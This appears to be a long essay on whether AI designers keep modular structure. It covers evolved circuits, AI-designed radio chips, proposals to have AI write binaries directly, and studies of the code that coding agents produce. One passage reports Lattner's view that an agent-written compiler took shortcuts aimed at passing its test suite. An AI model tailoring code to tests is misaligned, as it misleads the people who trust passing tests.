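A search that scores only performance can exploit interactions that a human designer would normally design out. Thompson's tone detector used 32 cells, some of which had no wired path to the output. In *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999), he and Paul Layzell explained how loops of oscillating cells amplified a small effect into a clean output. They had the working circuit and knew every connection, but they did not identify the effect, so they couldn't explain how the circuit kept time. They did rule out several candidates, including the chip's own heating.

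The circuit worked over the range of about 10 degrees Celsius that it was exposed to during evolution. Thompson and Layzell later scored each candidate on several chips at once, with different temperatures and supply voltages, and evolved a much more robust circuit. This fits the simulations in which networks gained structure by meeting several goals at once. A search uses whatever stays constant while it runs, so the first circuit's fragility came at least partly from the test conditions, not only from its lack of modules.

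Chips for wireless communication are a more recent case. A 60-gigahertz radio wave is about 5 millimetres long in air and roughly half that in a chip's insulating layers, so metal structures a fraction of a millimetre across affect one another even if they don't touch. Engineers usually choose familiar shapes, such as spirals and straight lines, keep them far enough apart that they hardly interact, and adjust their dimensions. This makes the layout modular, but it takes up space and excludes almost every possible shape.

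In *Deep-learning Enabled Generalized Inverse Design of Multi-port Radio-frequency and Sub-terahertz Passives and Integrated Circuits* (2024), Karahan, Liu and colleagues at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras divided the available area into small squares, each either metal or empty, instead of using the familiar shapes. Even a grid of 20 by 20 squares has $2^{400}$ patterns, or about $10^{120}$, and a full electromagnetic simulation of one pattern is slow. So they trained a neural network to predict how a pattern passes signals between its connection points, then used a search algorithm with those predictions to find patterns that met a given specification.

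The method produced designs in minutes. The researchers used it for several metal structures and for complete circuits that work across a wide band of frequencies. The results look like random blotches. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said in Princeton's announcement, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." He also said the method still had pitfalls that human designers have to correct.

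People understand more about these designs than the quotation suggests. The physics is well known, and an engineer can reliably predict what any of the patterns will do by simulating it. But the engineer can't say what a particular group of squares is for, or predict the effect of changing one square without running the simulation again. The search scored candidates with a model of the physics rather than on one particular chip, so a design should work on every chip made to the same standard. Thompson's circuit, by contrast, lost performance when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

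Each pattern also has a simple interface, a list of connection points and the signals that should pass between them. An engineer can connect it to ordinary amplifiers without knowing what the squares do. The design gives up modularity within the pattern but keeps it in the rest of the system.

### Machine code without source code

In software, Elon Musk predicts a much larger loss of structure. A compiler turns source code into a binary, a file of numeric instructions that a processor carries out. Musk made his prediction to staff at his AI company, xAI, at a meeting that Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) dates to 11 February. According to NDTV's *Why Elon Musk Says This Once Top Job May Be Dead*, he said he expected that, perhaps by the end of the year, nobody would bother with coding. AI would directly create "a much more efficient binary than can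 be done by any compiler". In August, according to Sina Finance's *马斯克：源代码即将变得和汇编语言一样* (2026), he said that source code would soon be like assembly language, a notation for machine instructions that few programmers still write, and that the next step was to abandon source code.

Machine code keeps few of the boundaries that people put into a program. Names, comments and the division into files are mostly gone, so if AI wrote only binaries, people would have no modular version to read.

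Late in the year, the published evidence covered only very small programs. ilsoftware.it's *Niente sorgenti né disassembler* describes experiments by George Xenos and Sotiris Giannopoulos, who gave GPT-6.1 Sol the bytes of finished programs as text. The model could not run commands, consult other files or correct its first answer. It worked out the options of a small statistics tool and found an anomaly in it. It also added features to a word counter, an encryption tool and a simple ledger by changing their bytes, and all three passed the researchers' tests. These results are impressive, but no file was larger than 70 kilobytes, and the model only read and patched existing programs. The statistics tool's source code is public, so the model may have seen it in training.

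The researchers estimated that analysing 10 megabytes in the same way would take about 24 million tokens, more than 20 times the largest context windows in common use. Writing a program of that size as bytes would presumably take about as many. *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* (engrlog, 2026) gives a price of $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, so one attempt would cost about $600. The same article gives a cost of under a dollar for compiling the whole Linux kernel. If the model got one token in a million wrong, it would produce a perfect file about once in 26 billion attempts.

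An AI could avoid most of those failures by writing the program in pieces and testing each one, but then the binary would have modules. The AI would also have to handle edits. Many machine instructions make the processor jump forwards or backwards by a set number of bytes, so if someone inserts ten bytes in the middle of a program, every jump that passes over that point has to change. Machine code therefore has high coupling for any editor, human or AI. A compiler recalculates the distances each time, but an AI that edits the binary has to find and correct them itself. Xenos and Giannopoulos asked for changes that did not make the files any larger, which removes much of this problem.

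Other objections apply mainly to people. engrlog points out that programmers can't usefully review a binary or compare two versions line by line, but an AI that reads bytes well could do both. However, a binary for one type of processor won't run on another, so an AI without source code would have to write and correct a separate version for each.

Rebuilding source code from a binary shows how much a compiler leaves out. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that Maurice Heumann's agents spent three months reconstructing the source code of a 2009 video game. The first month's code was very readable but wrong, with invented logic and incorrect types. Trying to rescue it took longer than starting again would have. He then compared each function with the original byte by byte, and 83 per cent now match. He estimated that the tokens would have cost between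 $200,000 and $250,000 at list prices, more than Sumner's figure for translating all of Bun, where the agents had the source code.

ilsoftware.it's *Il codice sorgente farà la fine dell'assembly* reports a less radical prediction from Charles Lamanna, a senior executive at Microsoft. He also compares source code to assembly language, but he expects a person to describe what the program should do, an AI to write the source code and an ordinary compiler to build the binary. llmtobinary, a website where an AI writes machine code byte by byte, is closer to Musk's idea, but its programs run on a virtual processor that its makers designed for the purpose.

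The computer scientist Nir Shavit predicts that source code will lose its structure even if it survives for a while. In MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), he argues that AI code looks modular because the models learned from people. Programs that play chess and Go also began by imitating people, but after training against themselves, they found moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. He expects models that train to optimise code to likewise drop human habits of clarity and structure. He adds that people won't need readable code for maintenance, because they can ask the AI that wrote a program to change it.

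The comparison with games is the weak point of Shavit's argument. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, much like the constant goal that produced tangled circuits in simulated evolution. Most programs have to keep changing, which gives an AI a reason to keep coupling low. The argument is stronger for names, comments and familiar layouts, which may matter less to an AI than module boundaries do, and for code with a fixed task and a clear score, such as the matrix calculation.

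### What compilers already do

Musk's promise of more efficient binaries matters only if modular source code leads to slow machine code. Often it doesn't, because compilers remove many of the boundaries. Suppose a tax module contains a function that returns the rate of value-added tax, 20 per cent, and the invoice module multiplies each price by 100 plus that rate. If the code were translated literally, the processor would jump to the tax module and back for every item. Instead, a compiler can copy the function's contents into the invoice code, which is called inlining. It can then add 100 and 20 in advance and put 120 straight into the multiplication.

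The binary is fast, but it now has no tax module, and the rate is spread across every place that uses it. If the government raises the rate to 21 per cent, a programmer only has to change one line in the source and compile the program again.

In his 1972 paper, Parnas warned that the index program whose modules hide design decisions could be much less efficient if every small function were a full procedure call, because the modules would call one another constantly. He suggested that tools should often insert a function's code directly where other modules use it. So the standard argument for information hiding has, from the start, allowed the program people edit to be structured differently from the program the machine runs.

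People trust compiled code that no one has read because compilers follow fixed rules. The blogger es617 notes that programmers already run machine code without reviewing it, and that AI replaces a predictable translator with an unpredictable one. Klaiber (2026), in *LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them*, adds that compilers need far less computation. An algorithm that decides where to put data in a chip's fast memory runs in milliseconds, while a language model uses billions of operations for each token. He expects models to call compilers as tools, as they already call existing programs to convert video. Glauber Costa, a veteran Linux developer quoted by engrlog, thinks an AI that became better than compilers would write a better compiler and use that.

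Compilers have limits, however. In the matrix example, the compiled C version still took more than a thousand times as long as the fastest one. Compilers rarely change a program's algorithm or the layout of its data, and they can't remove a boundary between programs that run on different computers. AI could close part of this gap without giving up source code. engrlog describes VecTrans, a 2025 system in which a language model rewrites source code so that a compiler can speed it up. It made programs 1.77 times faster on average. Orth writes in *Elon Musk* that AI models already beat compilers in some optimisation tests, but doesn't name the tests.

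### When an integral design is worth it

For software, the choice comes down to how often a program runs and how often it changes. If an integral version saves $s$ on each run, and each change costs an extra $c$ because the parts are tangled, then with $N$ runs and $k$ changes a year, the integral version is cheaper when

$$N s > k c$$

Suppose removing a program's module boundaries saves a millisecond per run on a processor that costs 4 cents an hour, but adds $50 to the cost of each change. If the program changes 20 times a year, the savings equal the added cost at about 90 billion runs a year, or 2,900 a second. A company that prints 10,000 invoices a day falls far short of this, while a widely used matrix multiplication library may far exceed it.

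AI agents change this balance mainly through $c$. If they reduce the extra cost of a change from $50 to $5, the break-even point falls to 290 runs a second, and more programs are worth tangling. Heydari and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model of networks. In their model, modularity is more useful when the surroundings are more varied and exchanges between parts take more resources, but less useful when each part can process more information. On this account, designers with fewer limits would build somewhat less modular systems even if nothing else changed.

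The formula leaves out mistakes, which may matter far more than the work of making a change. A tangled program is a reasonable choice only if someone can test it quickly and thoroughly. A matrix routine meets this condition easily because a slow, simple version can check its answers, but software that controls a hospital's equipment doesn't, because nobody can write down every situation it should handle.

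In physical products, removing module boundaries can be worthwhile even if it leaves the product hard to change. An aircraft burns extra fuel on every flight for each kilogram of unnecessary structure, and, unlike software, it has no compiler to remove the boundaries after the design is finished. Uncertainty can still favour modules where weight is expensive. Heydari and colleagues calculate that replacing one satellite with several smaller ones that fly together is worthwhile for some combinations of costs and risks.

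The radio chips suggest that AI may bring something like compilation to a few areas of physical design. An engineer writes a short specification for each structure, and the search turns it into a pattern that nobody could have drawn. If the specification changes, the engineer can run the search again instead of editing the old pattern. A designer who can regenerate a part this easily loses little by making its interior integral, if the specification is complete and the model used to check the result is accurate.

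## The structure of the code that AI agents write

In August 2025, a small team at OpenAI started a program in an empty repository and decided that people would write none of its code. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that five months later the repository held about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools, and that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had written all of them. Hundreds of people inside the company had used the program. Lopopolo, who worked on it, estimates that building it by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

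The program has strict internal boundaries. The team divided it into business areas, such as the app's settings, and gave every area the same six layers: types, configuration, data access, services, runtime and user interface. Dependencies between layers may run in only one direction along this sequence, which rules out loops. Features that every area needs, such as login, enter through a single interface. Automatic checks written by Codex reject any change that breaks these rules, and their error messages include instructions for fixing the problem. Within a layer, the agent has a lot of freedom.

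Lopopolo writes that teams usually postpone this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that with coding agents it is "an early prerequisite". His main reason is that Codex copies the patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones, so a poor shortcut can spread through the whole program. At first the team spent every Friday cleaning up. Later the engineers wrote general rules and had agents regularly search for violations and propose repairs. A predictable structure also helps an agent find what it needs without filling its context.

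People chose this architecture, so the project is evidence of what engineers found useful when managing agents, not of what agents would build on their own. The team had no version without the layers for comparison, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Codex. Lopopolo says that nobody yet knows how well such a program stays coherent over years.

### Agents that extend their own code

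*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents build when nobody chooses the structure for them. It contains 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At each checkpoint, the agent receives the code it wrote earlier and a new description of what the program must do, but no record of its earlier reasoning. The descriptions cover only the program's outward behaviour, and the agent never sees the tests.

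In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters assumptions about Python through its first version has to undo them later, which it could avoid by hiding the choice of language in a single module. Parnas had this kind of change in mind with his index program, except that here the agent doesn't know which decisions will change.

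Orlanski and colleagues tracked two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It relies on cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and rises by one with each simple "if" or loop. Each function has a mass of

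$$\text{mass} = \text{CC} \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code}}$$

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and ten functions of 16 lines with a complexity of 5. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 50 per cent.

The researchers tested 15 models, the newest of which, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since had successors. No agent completed a problem without failing at least one test. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8 per cent of checkpoints. Erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs, and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, the main function of Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because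 the agent wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options instead of writing one shared helper.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories. These averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, against 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' programs. Erosion also rose about five times as fast per checkpoint in the agents' programs as it did per sampled commit (a saved set of changes) in the typical repository, but this is weak evidence because a checkpoint adds a whole feature and a commit may change only a few lines. The difference in average erosion and verbosity is more informative, although the repositories do different jobs from the test programs.

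Neither measure counts the links between parts, so neither measures modularity directly. In the example above, splitting the large function into four would reduce erosion to zero, even if the four new functions depended on one another's internal details. Conversely, a long, complicated function can be a good module if its interface is simple. The results show that agents let the insides of their programs become tangled, but they are much weaker evidence about the boundaries between parts.

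### Asking for better structure

Orlanski and colleagues also tried adding instructions to avoid bad habits such as needless code and over-engineering. The table shows the results for three models, with the human repositories for comparison.

| Model | Instructions | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints with every test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | basic | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | quality | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
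| GPT 5.4 | basic | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | quality | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | basic | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| GPT 5.5 | quality | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| Human repositories | | 0.34 | 0.19 | |

With the quality instructions, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 wrote programs with less erosion than the average human repository, so these models can write tidier code than they do by default. In most cases the code started out better than without the instructions but still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved between the first checkpoint and the last.

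GPT 5.5 passed every test at 18 checkpoints with the quality instructions and at 29 without them, so the tidier programs didn't work better. If tangled functions were a major reason agents fail at later changes, halving erosion should have helped. Perhaps erosion matters little to an agent in programs of this size. The effort of tidying may also have left more edge cases unhandled, which would hide any benefit. Telling the agents to write a plan first had a smaller effect on erosion and also reduced the share of checkpoints passed.

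Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, had Claude Opus 4.8 make a longer series of changes, adding 60 business rules one at a time to the part of a small Java application that registers pet owners. One version of the application used Spring, a popular framework, and the agent could add each rule as another statement in an existing function. The other version used OfficeFloor, and each rule became a new function with a new connection to the others. Sagenschneider repeated the series ten times for each version under each of five sets of conditions, for a total of 6,000 changes.

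Agents that received no instructions about structure put about a third of their changes to the Spring version into one file. Giving agents the formula that scored the structure reduced this share to 12 per cent, close to the 11 per cent that the OfficeFloor version reached without any instructions. Total complexity hardly depended on the instructions, which mainly changed where the complexity was. In the Spring version, the agents that had the formula put more logic into classes that the framework calls automatically, and the average number of such classes rose from 3 to about 11. These classes don't appear in an ordinary map of which function calls which, so some of the complexity was hidden.

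Adding an AI reviewer brought related work together in the OfficeFloor version. The reviewer read each change and commented on its structure, and the agent that had made the change then revised it. The share of changes in the busiest file rose from 11 to 15 per cent, whereas none of the other instructions changed the structure of that version much. So the agents' own judgement about good structure led them to undo some of the separation that the framework encouraged.

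The next table compares the two versions over the last 12 changes, when the agents had no instructions about structure.

| | Spring | OfficeFloor |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that a fresh agent could recover from the code | 64% | 60% |
| Cost per change | $1.64 | $1.90 |
| Model time per change | 219 seconds | 295 seconds |
| Changes after which every test so far passed | 27% | 33% |

The more concentrated Spring code was cheaper and quicker to change, and a new agent understood it slightly better. These differences held when Sagenschneider combined all five sets of conditions. He is affiliated with OfficeFloor, which makes a result favoring Spring more credible. But the 60 rules added fewer than 1,000 lines of Java to the OfficeFloor version, about 10,000 tokens, and an agent can easily read that much before every change. Claude also probably saw far more Spring code than OfficeFloor code in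 training, which could explain part of the gap.

In both versions, the agents got almost every new rule right but often broke an older one while adding it. Asking for better structure usually made this worse. A plain request for well-structured code reduced the share of changes that left every test passing to 11 per cent for Spring and 5 per cent for OfficeFloor. These averages are rough, because most runs ended either near zero or fairly high.

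### Building on agent code and on human code

A more direct test of an agent's code is whether the next agent can work with it. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took coding tasks from four sets based on real repositories and removed the bodies of the functions involved in each task. An agent rewrote the missing code. This produced two versions of each program, one human-written and one partly agent-written, that passed the same tests. The same model then attempted the original task on both.

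The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, all of which now have newer versions. The table totals the results for the 406 tasks that the researchers could compare across all four models.

| Model | Tasks solved on human code | Tasks solved on agent code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 (53%) | 191 (47%) |
| GPT-5 | 187 (46%) | 187 (46%) |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 (52%) | 173 (43%) |
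| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 (53%) | 192 (47%) |

Three of the models did worse on agent code, and GPT-5 did equally well on both. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and involve more files. Averaged over the models, scores fell by 8.2 points on refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and by 4.1 points on fixing bugs.

Patel and colleagues then looked at the cases in which a model succeeded on one version and failed on the other. Standard measures of the rewritten code's complexity and length didn't predict which version the model would succeed on. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function checked its inputs or handled errors. For example, the human version might stop with an error when a value was missing, while the agent's version carried on with an empty value. Such a change multiplied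 the odds that the model would succeed only on the human version by 1.83. But all the predictors together explained only a small part of the differences.

How a function responds to bad input is part of its interface, because other code may rely on it. The agents kept every function's name and inputs but sometimes changed how it responded to bad input, and the existing tests didn't catch the change. The agents didn't choose where the boundaries went, because people had already divided the programs into functions and files. The finding is therefore more about careless handling of interfaces than about missing modules.

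The experiment may exaggerate the gap for two reasons. The repositories are public, so the models had probably seen some of the human versions in training. The researchers also had to discard cases in which the agent's rewritten code had already solved the later task, and these may have included some of the best agent code.

### Separate files and written rules

A program can look modular without being so. In *AI-Generated Smells*, Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) searched AI-written programs for code smells, patterns that often point to a deeper design problem. They found that agents put code in separate files that lack a coherent purpose of their own, which they call the "Modular Mirage". Baldwin and colleagues found a similar mismatch between nominal modules and real dependencies in human-written software.

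Zhu and colleagues produced the larger programs with MetaGPT, a framework that gives agents roles such as architect and engineer. This imitation of a software company may have encouraged the division into files. They also report that working programs were as likely as broken ones to have structural problems, and that a program's length predicted these problems almost perfectly. The link with length may partly reflect size alone, since a longer program has more places for problems. The individual models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, are now old.

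Agents seem to do better in repositories where people have already set the boundaries. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, studied the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in 3,346 open-source projects. Some of these files contain rules about which parts of the program may use which others, and they could check 184 such rules against the code. The code already broke 33 of the rules when they were written, and in 26 of those cases all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. Many of the rules described an architecture that the team wanted but didn't yet have.

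Ghimire and Damian then checked 7,480 later commits. Of the 1,728 with signs of an agent's involvement, 5 broke a rule (0.29 per cent), compared with 9 of the other 5,752 (0.16 per cent). With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance. They also cite a study by Larsen and Moghaddam that found no change in the number of architectural smells after Java projects adopted agents. People review much of the work in such projects, so this shows only that agents can work within an existing structure under supervision.

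An agent gets conflicting guidance when it finds a written rule and dozens of older violations of it. One project told agents not to use a certain Go library in its business code, which already used it in 107 places. If agents copy what they find, as Lopopolo reports, they could be more likely to copy the violations than to follow the rule. OpenAI's automatic checks avoid this problem by rejecting violations regardless of what the agent has read.

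### Do agents need better structure than they produce?

The poor structure in these studies has two possible explanations. Agents may not need modular code because tangled programs cause them little trouble. Or they may need it but fail to produce it, for example because their training rewarded them for passing the current tests and not for making the next change easier.

If agents don't need modular code, poor structure shouldn't hurt their later work. The evidence from small programs mostly fits this prediction. Sagenschneider's agents worked faster and more cheaply on the concentrated code, and GPT 5.5 passed no more tests after the erosion in its code fell by more than half. Trivedi and Schmitt's agent didn't fail more often on messy code either, and some of the programs in their study were large.

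The evidence that agents need structure comes mostly from larger projects. OpenAI's team found that a program growing to a million lines needed fixed layers and constant cleaning. In the 100,000-line compiler that Carlini's agents wrote, new features frequently broke old ones towards the end. Neither project had a comparison version, so other causes are possible. Patel and colleagues' better-controlled results show that agents perform worse with unreliable interfaces even when the rest of the structure is sound.

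Some results fit both explanations. In SlopCodeBench, the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the first and the last, and the share of programs that passed their core-feature tests fell from 64.6 to 35.5 per cent. Tangled code could cause both trends, but larger programs cost more to work on even when they are well organised, and the later requests may have been harder.

An agent's need for modularity most likely grows with the size of the program, because the agent has to trust the parts that no longer fit in its context. Nobody has tested this directly by letting agents choose the structure of programs of very different sizes and then measuring how well they cope with a long series of changes.

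The failure to produce good structure also seems real, at least for the models in these studies. Agents passed fewer tests when asked for better structure in the experiments by Orlanski and colleagues and in most of Sagenschneider's comparisons. Ghimire and Damian cite another study in which agents' average pass rate fell by 27 points when tasks added structural requirements such as layers. A skilled human engineer would need extra time to meet such requirements but wouldn't normally fail more tests. OpenAI's experience suggests that automatic checks work better than requests, since an agent can correct a violation as soon as a check reports it.

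### A textbook compiler

When agents do produce modular programs, they may only be copying people. Anthropic published the full history of Carlini's compiler, and Chris Lattner, who created the widely used set of compiler components LLVM, reviewed it in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He found that the first major commit already contained the basic architecture, with the classic sequence of stages that universities teach. The compiler's internal language, which sits between the C code and the machine code, had instructions that LLVM developers would recognise at once.

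Lattner called the result a "competent textbook implementation" and saw nothing novel in it. He thought Claude had learned from the code of LLVM and GCC and effectively translated large parts of both into Rust. He described language models as "distribution followers", which produce solutions near the centre of what people have already written. Several of the compiler's departures from good practice seemed aimed at passing the tests rather than handling C programs in general, and he doubted that it would work well beyond its test suite.

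The architecture was in place before any requirement had changed, before the 16 agents had got in one another's way, and while the program was still small, so these pressures can't have shaped it within the project. Those pressures, along with the limits of human memory, did act on the generations of people who developed the standard design. Claude inherited that design but may not share their reasons for it.

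Designers can benefit from a design they copied, as human engineers do when they learn standard designs from textbooks, often without rediscovering the reasons for them. But people who abandoned modules would soon run into the limits that made modules useful. If AI designers face weaker limits, copied modules could persist for a while as a habit and then disappear once training began to reward something else, as Shavit predicts. The modules would stay if changing requirements and divided work put enough pressure on AI designers.

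Orlanski and colleagues found twice as much erosion in agents' programs as in human repositories, so imitation of typical maintained human code doesn't fully explain what agents write. This may be because a model easily learns a standard architecture from finished programs, but learns less from them about when to stop and reorganise. Lopopolo's agents followed the patterns of the repository they were working in, so imitation can preserve good structure that people have put there as well as spread bad structure.

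### Telling imitation from pressure

Compilers are a poor test of whether agents would choose modules on their own, because textbooks agree on how to design one. Researchers could instead give agents problems with no standard solution, such as controlling an invented machine with its own instruction set, and measure the propagation cost of the code they write. If that code were modular, copying would be a less likely explanation, although a model could still be applying the general advice to divide a program into parts.

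Another test would vary the pressures while keeping the task the same. An agent might build a program alone or with 50 others, or with a context that fits the whole program or only a tenth of it. The designs should become more modular with many agents and small contexts if agents are responding to these pressures, but stay much the same if they are copying designs. Telling an agent that requirements will change isn't enough, because models are trained on plenty of human advice about preparing for change and could be repeating it.

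Training would provide a stronger test. Developers could take two copies of one model and reward the first for completing single tasks and the second for completing long series of changes to its own programs. Both rewards would depend only on whether the code works and how many tokens the model used, not on the code's structure. This would repeat the contrast between constant and varying goals in simulated evolution. If modules help an AI designer, the copy trained on long series should keep or strengthen the boundaries between modules, even as its names and layouts drift away from human habits. If both copies stopped writing modular code and performed just as well, the original structure was probably inherited from human code.

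Evidence from module size is easier to gather. The watchmaker model predicts that designers who make fewer mistakes will build larger modules. If agents' modules reflect their own error rates, they should grow as newer models make fewer mistakes, while modules copied from human code should stay at human sizes. This comparison needs programs whose owners let agents choose file sizes, which excludes OpenAI's, because its automatic checks limit file size.

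## Whether people could read an AI's modules

If AI designers keep building in modules, people benefit only if they can read those modules. The table gives one real system for each combination of modularity and legibility to an engineer.

| | Legible to an engineer | Opaque to an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| **Modular** | A password module | A radio chip with computer-designed metal patterns |
| **Integral** | Gas in a sealed container | Thompson's tone detector |

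The password module comes from Meng and Jackson's *What You See Is What It Does* (2025). It can set a user's password, check one, or test whether a proposed password meets the rules. Its specification includes a short scenario in which a user sets the password "secret", and then checking "secret" succeeds and checking "wrong" fails. The module calls no other module, and no other module depends on how it stores passwords. A language model wrote the specification, Meng and Jackson deleted a password-reset feature from it, and the model then wrote the code.

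The patterns on the radio chip are also modules with simple interfaces, but nobody can say what a particular square of metal is for. An AI's designs could likewise have simple interfaces between parts that no person can understand.

Gas shows that people can understand some systems that have no modules at all. A litre of air contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules, which mix constantly, so no group of them stays together as a part. Yet one short law predicts the pressure $P$ from the volume $V$, the amount of gas $n$, the absolute temperature $T$ and a constant $R$:

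$$PV = nRT$$

Halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. This law works because the pressure depends only on averages over the molecules. Few programs are like this, because one wrong character can change everything a program does. A short law is therefore unlikely to replace modules as a way to understand a program.

Thompson's tone detector was integral, and even he couldn't explain how it kept time.

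### How large the modules might be

AI designers could build modular systems that people can't read, by making the modules much bigger. Suppose designers make each module about as large as they can hold in mind. People might then divide a million-line program into 5,000 modules of 200 lines. An AI that fills half of a million-token context window with one module might divide it into 20 modules of 50,000 lines.

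This is a model of what might happen, and its numbers are illustrative. Suppose any line can affect any other line in its module, but modules affect one another only through their interfaces. Describing an interface takes 10 lines for a small module and 500 for a large one, and a person reads 500 lines an hour.

| | 5,000 modules of 200 lines | 20 modules of 50,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Lines to read before changing one line safely | 200 | 50,000 |
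| Time this takes a person | 24 minutes | 100 hours |
| Tokens this takes an AI agent | 2,000 | 500,000 |
| Pairs of modules that might interact | 12,497,500 | 190 |
| Time for a person to read every interface | 100 hours | 20 hours |

A person could learn the outline of the 20-module program in half a working week. If one module turned orders into invoices, its interface would list what an order must contain, what the invoice will contain and which errors can occur. The reader could then test the module, trace a wrong invoice to it by comparing its input with its output, or replace it with another that satisfies the same interface.

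A person could not tell from the interface why the module applies discounts before tax, what it does with an order the interface doesn't cover, or whether it also does something nobody asked for, such as keeping copies of customers' addresses. To learn any of this, they would have to read the 50,000 lines or trust an AI's account of them.

The design with 5,000 modules makes small changes easy for people but has too many interfaces for anyone to remember, so its designers would have to group the modules into larger ones.

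The model probably overstates the difference between the two designs. An agent could build a 50,000-line module from 250 fairly separate pieces, and a person could read one piece at a time, with some risk of missing a link to another. Human memory is also a poor predictor of the size of human-designed modules. But the watchmaker model also predicts larger modules for AI designers, because they may make fewer mistakes.

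Little public data exists on how large agents make their modules. The files in the browser that Cursor's agents wrote average roughly 1,000 lines, while those in Bun's Zig code, which people designed, averaged about 370. These are different kinds of program, the Bun figure leaves out comments, and a file is not always a module. Still, both averages are far below 50,000 lines. Lopopolo doesn't say what limit OpenAI's automatic checks set on file size.

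Small files have also had a practical advantage for agents. In *modular & legible software for AI (& human) coders*, Jackson (2026) quotes a developer from a 2025 trial by METR whose AI tool failed to apply its edits properly and began changing random parts of the file. The developer thought such failures had a lot to do with the file's size. Newer tools may handle large files better.

### What a reader needs besides boundaries

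Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, argues that human and AI programmers both need software that is modular and legible. He sums up legibility as "what you see is what it does", meaning that the code should describe the behaviour users observe, in the same terms. Modules can fail to do this when one module does several jobs, which Jackson calls conflation, or when one job is spread over several modules, which he calls fragmentation.

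His example of fragmentation is a version of RealWorld, a demonstration blogging site that programmers have built more than a hundred times with different tools. When a reader marks an article as a favourite, the module for users adds the article to a list, and the module for articles updates a count. Neither module is dedicated to favourites, so a programmer who wants to change how favourites work has to find both pieces of code. Meng and Jackson looked at three versions of the site and found that the code often broke its own structural rules. For instance, code that was supposed to go through a separate data layer sometimes went straight to the database.

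*Making Software Meaningful* (Meng, Namazov and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a program divided into components with clear interfaces is modular only if each component also stands for something that makes sense on its own. The paper treats this requirement as part of modularity, but it is easier to see as a condition for people to read the code, because giving a module a meaningless name doesn't change its links to other modules.

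Large systems show that dividing a system into modules is not enough to make it easy to understand. Jackson's slides describe the British bank Monzo as having more than 1,500 services with 9,300 dependencies between them, under the heading "microservice dependency hell". That is only about six dependencies per service, so a programmer might understand one service quite easily, but tracing a single payment could still mean following calls through many services.

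Jackson's remedy is to build programs from "concepts", modules that each provide one function users would recognise, such as posting, commenting or notifying. Concepts never call one another. Separate rules connect them, such as "when someone comments on a post, notify the post's author". Someone who has never programmed can read that rule and say whether it is the right one.

Meng and Jackson tested the idea by having a language model write the server side of RealWorld. The model worked on one concept at a time, without seeing the others, and got almost every concept right on the first attempt, but the rules took several rounds. At one point the program lacked a rule that only a comment's author may delete it, and the standard tests for RealWorld didn't check for this.

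The missing rule shows a limit of reading modules one at a time. Each concept guarantees something by itself, such as that a login succeeds only with the right password. But whether strangers can delete comments depends on several concepts and rules together, and someone reading only one of them can't tell that a rule is missing.

The rules did help when something went wrong. When a user tried to register with an unacceptable password and then tried again with a good one, the program reported that the account already existed. The program keeps a log that links each action to the rule that caused it, so Meng and Jackson could pick out the few rules involved and give them to a language model. The model traced the error to the program creating the account before checking the password. The repair added two rules and changed one, without breaking anything else.

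The method's inventors ran this small case study, and they haven't yet compared their version of the site systematically with ordinary ones. They admit that splitting the behaviour into so many small rules made it harder to see the full course of events at a glance. Rules can also read a concept's stored data directly, so reorganising that data may break rules elsewhere. Parnas wanted information hiding to prevent this sort of problem.

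People get much of the meaning of code from its names. Meng and colleagues note that two functions called "accept" and "acknowledge" could contain identical instructions yet have very different consequences for their users. Names can also mislead. Facebook's "angry" button let users express displeasure with a post, but for some years the system counted a click as a sign of interest, with five times the weight of a "like". Someone who read only the label would have predicted the opposite effect on what other people saw.

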